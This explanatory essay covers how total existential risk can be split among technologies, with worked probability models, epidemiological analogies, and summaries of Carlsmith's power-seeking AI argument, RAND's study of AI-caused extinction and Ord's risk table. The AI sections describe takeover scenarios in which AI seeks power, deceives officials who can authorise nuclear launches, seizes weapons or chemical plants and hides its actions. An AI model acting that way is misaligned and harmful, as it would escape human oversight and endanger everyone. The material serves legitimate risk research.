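# How total existential risk divides among technologies: joint and single-source risk models

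## What a share of total existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would ruin humanity's prospects just as permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His definition, which appears in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Researchers discuss causes such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), extreme climate change and natural events such as asteroid impacts. Some researchers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, have estimated both the risk from each cause and the total risk. In 2020, Ord put the total for the next hundred years at one in six.

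Some existential risk can belong to more than one cause, so a single cause's share of the total depends on the rule used to divide the joint part. For example, two technologies might each be sufficient to destroy humanity in the same possible future, or each might be harmless without the other.

### Catastrophe, source, total risk and hazard rate

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why analysts worry about more than extinction. Humanity might survive an all-out nuclear war in small numbers, at subsistence level, and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves therefore considers definitions on which a catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the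 expected value of humanity's future. She mentions 90% as the threshold and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. The definition affects how much of the total risk each source accounts for. A source that is more likely to cripple civilisation than to cause extinction, as nuclear war might be, will tend to have a larger share on a broad definition than on one that counts only extinction.

Total existential risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe of any kind occurs within a stated period. A source is a technology or natural process that someone names as the cause of a possible catastrophe. Comparing sources by their share of total risk treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. According to *Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, this assumption is usually safe because all such outcomes fall so far short of what humanity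 might have achieved. The entry gives two exceptions. Some catastrophes would create astronomical suffering as well as destroy what is good. And a technology, such as AI, can raise the risk while also raising what humanity could achieve if it survives. In these cases, a source's share of the probability may differ from its share of the expected loss.

The length of the period also matters. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If the hazard rate is constant at h, humanity survives for a time t with probability e^(−ht), and the risk over that time is 1 − e^(−ht). A rate of 0.58 per century gives a risk of 44% over one century, which is lower than 58% because the rate applies only while no catastrophe has happened yet. Over five centuries, the same rate gives a risk of 94%. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad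 2023) argues that calculations of the value of preventing catastrophe often mistakenly focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in a single period.

### Single-source, joint and aggregate models

A single-source model represents one source of risk and leaves out the others or holds them fixed. It gives a stand-alone risk, the probability that the source would cause a catastrophe in the period if no other source struck first. A joint model represents several sources separately and specifies how they depend on one another. An aggregate model has one overall hazard rate and no information about where the hazard comes from.

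Suppose a single-source model gives source A a stand-alone risk of 30% this century. Total risk is then at least 30%, but A's share of it depends on the background risk, meaning the existential risk from all other sources. With no background risk, removing A would eliminate the total risk. With a background risk of 20%, independent of A, removing A would remove 55% of the total. With a background risk of 50%, it would remove 23%. Thorstad also lists neglect of background risk as an error. An aggregate model gives the total risk but not each source's share. For example, a hazard rate of 0.58 per century implies a total risk of 44%, however that risk is divided among sources.

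### Two independent sources

Let A stand for the event that source A would cause an existential catastrophe this century if no other source struck first, and let B stand for the same event with source B. A catastrophe happens if at least one of the two is true. The probability of this union is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term corrects for histories in which both sources would have struck, which the sum of the first two terms counts twice. With three sources one subtracts the three pairwise overlaps and adds back the triple overlap, and the formula grows quickly from there. Going through survival is easier. Humanity survives the century only if it survives every source, and if the sources are independent (knowing that one would strike carries no information about the others) the survival probabilities multiply:

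total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If A and B have independent stand-alone risks of 30% and 20%, humanity survives with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The total risk is therefore 44%, which is six points less than the sum because of the overlap, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Of the 44 points, 24 are cases in which only A would have caused a catastrophe, 14 are cases in which only B would have, and 6 are cases in which both would have.

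The removal share of a source is the fraction by which total risk would fall without it. Without A, the total falls from 44% to B's 20%, a drop of 24 points, or 55% of the total. Without B, it falls to A's 30%, a drop of 14 points, or 32%. The two shares sum to 86%. The remaining 14% is the overlap, the histories in which A and B would each cause an existential catastrophe, so removing only one would not save humanity.

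A source's first-cause share is the fraction of total risk in which that source strikes first. Calculating it requires an assumption about timing. If the hazard rates are constant, A's is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 per century and B's is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. A then contributes 61.5% of the combined hazard at every moment, so it comes first in 61.5% of catastrophes and B in 38.5%. First-cause shares always sum to 100%, since only one source can be first, but they change with the timing even when the stand-alone risks stay at 30% for A and 20% for B. If all of B's danger fell in the early decades and all of A's in the later ones, B would come first whenever both would have struck, and A's share would drop to 24/44, or 55%. With the dates reversed, it would rise to 30/44, or 68%.

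Game theorists have a further rule, the Shapley value, which they use to divide the proceeds of cooperation. It takes a participant's marginal contribution, the change that occurs when the participant joins, and averages it over every order in which the participants could join. With risks, one can average over the orders of removal. If A goes first, the total falls from 44% to 20%, by 24 points. If A goes after B, it falls from 30% to zero, by 30 points. The average is 27. For B the two figures are 14 and 20, and the average is 17. Together they make up the full 44 points, so the rule has split the overlap evenly. In general, if R(S) is the total risk when only the sources in a set S exist, source i among n sources receives

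φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [R(S with i) − R(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

The case for this rule is that it alone satisfies four axioms: the parts add up to the whole, interchangeable participants receive equal parts, a participant who never changes anything receives nothing, and the values for two games played together are the sums of the values for each. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) points out that dropping any one axiom allows infinitely many other rules, and proposes reporting how much a marginal contribution varies between orders. In the example, its standard deviation is three points for both A and B, which is large relative to B's 17.

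The Shapley value gives A 61.4% of the total, almost exactly its first-cause share. The two shares nearly match because, with constant hazard rates, each source comes first in about half of the overlap.

If the sources are independent and their risks are small, the different meanings of "share" give nearly the same numbers. With risks of 3% and 2%, the total is 4.94%, the removal shares are about 60% and 39%, and the first-cause shares are about 60% and 40%. The measures diverge over longer periods. If the hazard rates behind the 30% and 20% persist for five centuries, removing A cuts the total by only 29% and removing B by 12%, because the remaining source would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The first-cause shares are still 61.5% and 38.5%.

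### Sources that overlap, help each other or need each other

If the risks from A and B are not independent, their stand-alone values of 30% and 20% don't determine the total. The total could be as low as 30%, if B would strike only in histories where A would too, or as high as 50%, if the two would never strike in the same history. Risk factors are conditions, such as great-power war, that raise existential risk without being the final cause. A risk factor shared by A and B can push the total towards the low end. For example, a war that made A and B dangerous at the same time would concentrate both dangers in the same histories.

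Dependence of that sort affects only how the dangers coincide, whereas interaction means that one source changes the probability or severity of catastrophe from another. Suppose B's stand-alone risk is 20% in a world with A and 10% in a world without it, much as AI might make engineered pandemics more likely by helping people to create them. The total risk is still 44%, but removing A now reduces it to 10%, so A's removal share is 77%. B's is still 32%, and the two sum to 109%. The first-cause shares do not change, because a catastrophe caused by B is still counted as B's even if A made it more likely.

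At the extreme, catastrophe needs both sources. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions at once, so it is at most as probable as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. Real disasters can mix the two, as when either A and B together or C alone would cause one. If A and B are both necessary, and their conditions are independent with probabilities of 30% and 20%, catastrophe has a probability of 6%. Removing either source reduces that to zero, so each has a removal share of 100% but no stand-alone risk. Averaging over the orders in which the sources can be removed gives each three percentage points, even though A's condition is 1.5 times as likely as B's.

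| Structure | Total risk | Removal share of A | Removal share of B | Average over orders of removal | First-cause share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | 44% | 55% | 32% | A 27 points, B 17 | 61.5% (constant hazard rates) |
| Never both in one history | 50% | 60% | 40% | A 30, B 20 | 60% |
| B would strike only where A would too | 30% | 33% | 0% | A 20, B 10 | 33% to 100%, depending on timing |
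| A's existence doubles the risk from B | 44% | 77% | 32% | A 32, B 12 | 61.5% (constant hazard rates) |
| Catastrophe needs both | 6% | 100% | 100% | A 3, B 3 | No clear meaning |

The two meanings of "share" differ most in the third row. If B always struck first in the histories where both would strike, B would be the first cause of two thirds of all catastrophes, but abolishing it would not lower the century's risk at all, because A would still cause a catastrophe later in the century in each of those histories. Abolishing B would delay those catastrophes, but a probability for the whole century doesn't reflect the delay.

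### Attributable fractions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide deaths among smoking, diet, blood pressure and other risk factors. Their standard measure is the attributable fraction, which Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes as

AF = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] / P(D),

where D is the disease over a given period. If the exposure really causes the disease, this is a removal share with disease in the place of catastrophe. People also read it as the proportion of disease that the exposure causes, and Levine insists that the two readings are not equivalent.

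Attributable fractions for different exposures can sum to more than 100% because of the model of causation that much of epidemiology uses. In this model, a case of disease arises when a sufficient set of component causes comes together, and it would not have arisen if any one of them had been missing. A heart attack that required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol therefore counts in full towards each. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll from different risk factors?* (2023) gives an example with five hypothetical deaths. Removing hepatitis C prevents 60% of them, removing smoking also prevents 60%, and removing both prevents 80%. At least two of the five deaths could therefore be prevented by removing either factor alone, and adding the two fractions to get 120% counts those deaths twice.

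Real estimates can also sum to more than 100%. For deaths from oesophageal cancer, the 2017 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study attributed 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that these shares sum to 115.8%, which leaves no room for other causes. For ischaemic heart disease, *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* puts the sum at almost 270%.

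The shares in the independent example summed to less than 100% for the opposite reason. Each source was sufficient alone, so cases in which both would have caused a catastrophe counted towards neither share. With two sources and no background risk, removal shares sum to more than 100% exactly when the combined risk exceeds the sum of the risks each source would pose alone, and to less than 100% when it is below that sum. The same shortfall arises in epidemiology. Levine cites work by Sander Greenland and James Robins that distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a causal part. The attributable fraction usually underestimates the proportion of etiologic cases by a wide margin.

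One way to make the shares sum to 100% is to remove the factors in sequence. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a factor's sequential fraction as the further fall in disease from removing it after certain others, divided by the original amount of disease. In the 30% and 20% example, removing A first gives A 55% and B 45%, while removing B first gives B 32% and A 68%. The shares sum to 100% in either order, and averaging them over the orders gives the Shapley division. Kargin reports that Land and Gefeller applied this method to heart attacks. Incidence would be 77% lower with no smoking and none of three cholesterol abnormalities. Of those 77 percentage points, the Shapley value assigned about 41 to one type of cholesterol (LDL), 21 to smoking, and 8 and 7 to the other two types.

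Ferguson and colleagues also found a flaw in most calculations of sequential fractions. A change of diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so a later treatment for blood pressure has less effect. The calculations accounted for the strokes already prevented but left the distribution of blood pressure unchanged. The researchers corrected this with a causal network, in which removing one factor changes the factors downstream of it, and fitted it to data from a stroke study in 32 countries. The same problem arises in the example above, where A doubles B's danger. A model that held B at 20% after removing A would give A a removal share of 55%, when the true figure is 77%.

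Another option is to leave the joint part undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reassigns the oesophageal cancer deaths this way, attributing 41.9% to the five factors acting separately, about 33% to interactions among them, and the remaining quarter to other causes. For A and B, this would mean reporting 24 points for A only, 14 for B only and 6 for both. That takes three numbers where people usually want one, but it shows the overlap instead of dividing it by an arbitrary rule.

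Levine's main objection is that a removal share assumes somebody can remove the exposure and change nothing else. She argues that the number means little until one can name an intervention that would do this. Persuading people to eat less and exercise more would affect mortality differently from mass liposuction, though both would reduce obesity. Similarly, a treaty against building advanced AI, a delay of 20 years and a technical method for making it safe would each "remove" the source, but with different effects on pandemics, war and other risks. Levine also shows that a broad definition of the exposure inflates the fraction. If the exposure is being over 15, one could report an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer. Someone who counted "modern technology" as a single source would also get a share close to 100% for everything except natural catastrophes, but would learn little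 about what to do.

### What a record of first causes can reveal

Statisticians call causes of death competing risks when each could end the same life but only the first to occur does. Researchers can observe when an animal died and from what cause, but not when it would have died from another cause. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that such data alone cannot establish whether the causes are independent.

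His set-up gives each animal a potential survival time Yᵢ for every cause i, the age at which it would die if i were the only risk. The actual survival time is the smallest of these. The net survival probability, P(Yᵢ > t), describes a hypothetical world in which only cause i exists, and one minus this is a stand-alone risk. The crude survival function, Qᵢ(t), is the probability that the animal lives to age t and later dies of cause i in the real world, with all causes present. Researchers estimate crude functions from experiments, and first-cause shares follow directly from them. But researchers want the net probabilities, because those would show what would happen if a cause were eliminated.

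Tsiatis showed that for any set of crude functions, there is a set of independent potential survival times that reproduces it exactly. To construct it, one divides the rate at which animals die of cause i at age t by the proportion still alive, and treats the result as the hazard of an independent cause. This independent model matches the data perfectly however strongly the causes actually depended on one another, and it is one of infinitely many joint distributions that do. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, although Tsiatis remarked that researchers often expressed satisfaction when they found one.

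His numerical example shows how large the error can be. Two causes of death have constant net hazards of 0.1 and 0.2, and a third parameter makes them dependent, so that an animal that would survive one cause for a long time tends to die early from the other. When that parameter is 0.1, the true chance of surviving the first cause alone to age 5 (in arbitrary units) is 61%. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 17%, even with perfect data.

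The same thing can happen with sources A and B. Imagine records of thousands of planets like Earth over one century. A destroyed civilisation first on 27% of them, B did on 17%, and 56% survived. Independent stand-alone risks of 30% and 20% with constant hazard rates would produce this record. So would stand-alone risks of 27% and 17% that never coincide, in which case removing A would save all 27% and its removal share would be 61.5%. The record would also be the same if every planet that fell to one source would otherwise have fallen to the other within the century. Both stand-alone risks would then be 44%, and removing A would leave no more planets surviving at the end of the century. The limits of 27% and 44% on A's stand-alone risk are an instance of bounds that the statistician A. V. Peterson derived. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right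 censor each other* describes these bounds as sharp at each point in time, so the record alone cannot narrow the range for A's risk over the century. If removing A also changed the danger from B, A's removal share could also exceed 61.5%.

Causes of death can plausibly be dependent even in ordinary medicine. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* gives the example of heart disease and cancer. If they share risk factors that the analyst has not included, a death from one carries information about the risk of the other, and the data cannot be used to test for this. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) provides a partial solution. It shows that, for two standard families of models, information on individual characteristics overturns the negative result under certain conditions. This requires many individuals who differ in measurable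 ways, and assumptions about how those differences affect the hazards.

Tsiatis showed that even precisely known crude functions do not determine the net ones. For existential catastrophe, researchers lack the crude functions too, because there is only one humanity and no recorded case, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Survival is weak evidence about the total risk and, taken alone, no evidence about how it splits. The probability of surviving a century is one minus the total risk, so two models that both put the total at 44% give survival the same 56% probability, even if nearly all the risk comes from A in one model and from B in the other. The remedy that Heckman and Honoré found cannot be used with a single case. Researchers also cannot run routine checks, such as testing whether the risks from AI and nuclear weapons interact. *Population fraction of Parkinson’s disease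 attributable to preventable risk factors*, for example, reports a combined fraction from a product formula only after testing each pair of risk factors for interaction and finding no sign of it.

Researchers have evidence about parts of the problem from near misses, smaller disasters, experiments and the behaviour of the technologies themselves. To estimate a technology's share of the total risk from this evidence, they need assumptions about how the sources of risk affect one another. Tsiatis concluded that a realistic treatment of competing risks requires an analysis of the biology, which his model of potential survival times could not provide. Existential risk similarly requires an analysis of whether a given technology makes another more dangerous, makes it less dangerous, or would arrive too late to matter.

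## Two studies of risk from AI alone

Much research on existential risk deals with one technology at a time. Two reports on AI show how far such research can support conclusions about total risk. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimated the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe. A 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction but gave no probability.

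### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about AI that seeks power over people to achieve goals its developers did not intend. Following Ord, he loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Permanent loss of control to AI can therefore count even if humans survive.

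Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

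| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
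| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product does not assume that the premises are independent, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier premises.

The first figure is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of failing, mainly because specialised systems might perform most tasks and planning agents might prove less useful than expected. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to remove every tendency to seek power from a system, but thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that tests would reveal many problems before deployment. The fourth requires that people fail to respond adequately to smaller failures. He gave the fifth only 40% because damage of $1 trillion, about six times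 the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the disempowerment of humanity.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Doubling either of the 40% figures would produce a change of that size. Treating the first premise as certain, with the others unchanged, raises the original estimate to about 8%. Both of his totals are now dated, and he described the original as highly unstable. It ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values. He also warned that most of the people with whom he discussed the subject were already worried about it.

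A long chain of premises can bias the estimate downward. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 80% will reach at most 26% with six premises and 11% with ten. People may also not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so underestimate the later ones. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this did little to remove the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

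Other critics object to the conjunctive form itself. An EA Forum post contrasts Carlsmith's model with that of Nate Soares, an AI researcher who treats catastrophe as the result of any one of several conditions. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding catastrophe, when the aim should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that view, a world could go years without all six steps occurring and still not be safe, and the model would understate the danger. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build such systems without strong incentives, such as out of scientific curiosity. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases.

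In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quotes his concern about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. If the hazard rate were constant, 10% in ten years would mean about 1.05% a year, compared with 0.22% for Carlsmith's 10% between 2022 and 2070. Hubinger's estimate also covers only extinction, while Carlsmith's includes disempowerment.

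Such numbers are personal judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the objection that they are gut feelings, and adds that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Carlsmith's probabilities are also subjective, but readers who disagree with a step can change its probability and recalculate.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

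RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team defined extinction as the death of every human being, which excluded the collapse of civilisation. They examined whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

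They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. AI might bring about a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people making those decisions, or if it took control of the weapons without authorisation. But the team found no plausible way for such a war to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

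Pathogens were a more serious threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the researchers could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and could not rule it out.

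The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis. It was the most definite physical threat of the three, but the team had the least to say about AI's part in it, which they acknowledge is unclear.

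According to Vermeer, AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance.

The conditions form a model without numbers in which every condition must hold, so extinction by AI can be no more likely than the least likely condition. The last condition is hard to meet, because killing most people would probably shut down the power supplies and data centres that AI now depends on. RAND concluded that extinction by any of the three routes was implausible unless an actor intended it, and that such an actor would face major constraints. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that developers could create AI with all four capabilities,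 perhaps by accident.

The team mostly assessed the routes one at a time, but acknowledged that a real adversary might combine them. A pathogen that killed less than 99% of people could still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. Survivors of any disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Assessing each route separately can miss these interactions.

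The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three routes. It also argues that RAND's criterion is too strict. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory infers that AI could take control after killing very few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The example shows that conquest can require few deaths, but not that AI could win such a conflict, a step to which Carlsmith assigned a 40% probability. The objection to RAND's criterion is still valid, because the criterion excludes permanent disempowerment, the outcome in Carlsmith's argument.

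Vermeer's Scientific American article also explains why RAND produced no probability. Forecasters often put AI extinction risk by 2100 at between 0% and 10%, and his team doubted that such predictions help policymakers. A finding that extinction is possible but very hard is compatible with AI making up almost none of the total risk, or nearly all of it. RAND's analysis of nuclear weapons does apply beyond AI. If all existing warheads could not kill everyone when AI launched them, they could not do so when people launched them. Nuclear weapons would then add little to extinction risk with or without AI, apart from the danger to weakened survivors. This reasoning applies less to existential risk on the broader definition, which does not require that everyone dies.

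### What one probability implies about a share

For a given period and definition of catastrophe, total risk T is at least p, the stand-alone risk from AI, because every history in which AI would cause a catastrophe ends in one, whether from AI or from something else that strikes first. Since T is at most 1, the ratio p/T lies between p and 100%. If p is 10%, AI would have caused a catastrophe in between 10% and 100% of the histories that end in one.

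This ratio counts every history in which AI would have caused a catastrophe, even if another source caused one first. AI's first-cause share cannot exceed this ratio, and its removal share can exceed it only if AI also makes other sources more dangerous. If we know only p, the removal share could be as low as zero, because some other source might cause a catastrophe in every history in which AI would.

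The range narrows if one also knows q, the probability that at least one of the other sources would cause a catastrophe. T is smallest with the greatest possible overlap and largest with the least, so

max(p, q) ≤ T ≤ min(p + q, 1).

If p is 10% and q is 7% (roughly Ord's total minus his 10% for AI), then T is between 10% and 17%, and p/T is between 59% and 100%. If AI and the other sources are independent, T is 16.3% and p/T is 61%.

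The removal share falls as the overlap between AI and the other sources grows, even though AI figures in more of the catastrophes. If AI does not affect the other sources, removing it leaves a risk of q, so its removal share is (T − q)/T. This is 59% when AI and the other sources never coincide, and 30% when the others would cause a catastrophe only in cases where AI would too.

The next table keeps q at 7% and varies p from Carlsmith's low case through his original and revised figures to his high case.

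| Risk from AI (p) | Total risk (T) | p/T | Removal share without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% to 8% | 12.5% to 14% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 5% | 7% to 12% | 42% to 71% | 0% to 42% |
| 10% | 10% to 17% | 59% to 100% | 30% to 59% |
| 40% | 40% to 47% | 85% to 100% | 82.5% to 85% |

Dependence between AI and the other sources makes little difference at the two ends of the table. Most of the uncertainty about AI's share comes from p. A joint model would help most in the middle rows, where AI and the other sources pose risks of similar size.

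The formula also requires p and q to refer to the same period. Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, so combining it with a background risk of 7% for a century would be a mistake. If the background hazard is constant, 7% per century is about 0.7% per decade, which raises the lower limit on p/T for the decade from 59% to 93%. Similarly, an estimate that covers only extinction does not belong in the same calculation as one that includes disempowerment.

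A smaller difficulty is that Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that the whole chain comes true by 2070. In principle, it already allows for another catastrophe stopping the chain first, so it is slightly lower than a stand-alone risk. If the background risk over the same years is 7% and hazard rates are constant, a stand-alone risk of 5.1% gives about a 4.9% chance that an AI catastrophe happens first. This difference is trivial compared with his range of 1% to 40%.

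### What the label "AI" covers

Carlsmith's estimate excludes AI failures that involve no power-seeking and cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so it does not cover all existential risk from AI. Public estimates of AI "doom" are often less specific. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for both people using AI as a weapon and AI escaping human control.

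Suppose power-seeking AI has a risk of 10% and everything else has a risk of 7%, with no overlap, and that 3 of those 7 percentage points are cases in which people use AI to cause the catastrophe. The total risk is 17% however the causes are labeled. AI's share of that total is 10/17, or 59%, if the category includes only power-seeking AI, and 13/17, or 76%, if it also includes people's use of AI.

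A risk category can also include events that other researchers count under a different one. Carlsmith lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, drones, and attacks on food, water and air among the means that AI might use against humanity. RAND's researchers built their whole analysis around AI that acts through other dangers. But *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, lists nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology as separate threats. A pandemic that someone creates with AI's help could then count as either an AI risk or an engineered biology risk.

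If both headings include the same events, adding them overstates the total. For example, if AI's 10% and the 7% for other sources both include the same 5 points, for events in which AI acts through nuclear weapons or pathogens, the true total is 12%, not 17%, and AI is involved in 83% of it, not 59%. If those events require both AI and the weapon or pathogen, removing AI cuts the total by 83% and removing the other sources cuts it by 58%. These shares sum to more than 100%, as can happen with risk factors that jointly cause a disease.

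Even this assumes that AI would fail without the weapons. Carlsmith points out that AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. AI might switch to another method if one became unavailable, and the weapons' removal share would then be lower than 58%. Calculating that share requires knowing which other methods AI would have, and RAND's separate assessments of three routes do not provide that information.

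### The case for studying one source

Single-source studies are still useful because they can show how a catastrophe would happen, which a list of probabilities cannot. Because Carlsmith separated his argument into steps, other researchers can look for evidence about each one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to its own claims about AI systems, including whether they will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. RAND's four conditions suggest what to monitor, such as AI's control over chemical plants or its ability to operate without human maintenance. The Existential Risk Observatory rejects RAND's conclusion but found the report useful on AI's capacity to deceive people who can authorise nuclear weapons.

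A single-source study can also justify action without estimating that source's share of total risk. Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A passenger can refuse to board such a plane without knowing how much of their total risk of death comes from flying. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. The first three would reduce the danger whether or not AI was involved, and he argues that safety research would also prevent lesser but more certain harms.

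Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off formally. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that waiting to see what happens would be irresponsible. They disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much risk the benefits justify, so a better estimate of AI's share of total existential risk would not settle the dispute.

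Background risk still affects how much an intervention achieves, but less than it affects AI's share of total risk (p/T). Suppose a safety measure cuts the stand-alone risk from AI from 10% to 5%, and the other sources are independent of AI. The measure reduces total risk by 4.65 percentage points if background risk is 7%, and by 2.5 points if it is 50%. The benefit falls by less than half between the two cases, while p/T before the measure falls from 61% to 18%.

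## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated total existential risk at one in six and gave an estimate for each source. The total covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, though the press sometimes describes it as a chance of extinction, as in the title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023).

### The estimates

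The figures are Ord's best guesses in 2020 for the following 100 years.

| Source | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
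| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

A catastrophe counts if humanity passes the point of no return within the 100 years, even if the worst effects come later. For an asteroid, the point of no return would be the last moment when people could still deflect it or store enough food. Disasters that kill billions but leave humanity able to recover do not count, though AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) notes that they are probably far more likely.

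Ord meant the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be a factor of three higher or lower. He also warned readers not to treat them as completely objective.

### How Ord arrived at them

In an interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains that he kept the scientific figures in his book separate from the table, which contains his own judgements. For example, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century is about 1 in 200. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from such an eruption at 1 in 10,000, which implies that about one eruption in 50 would cause one.

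Ord estimated a 10% risk from AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Carlsmith uses the same method with six steps instead of two.

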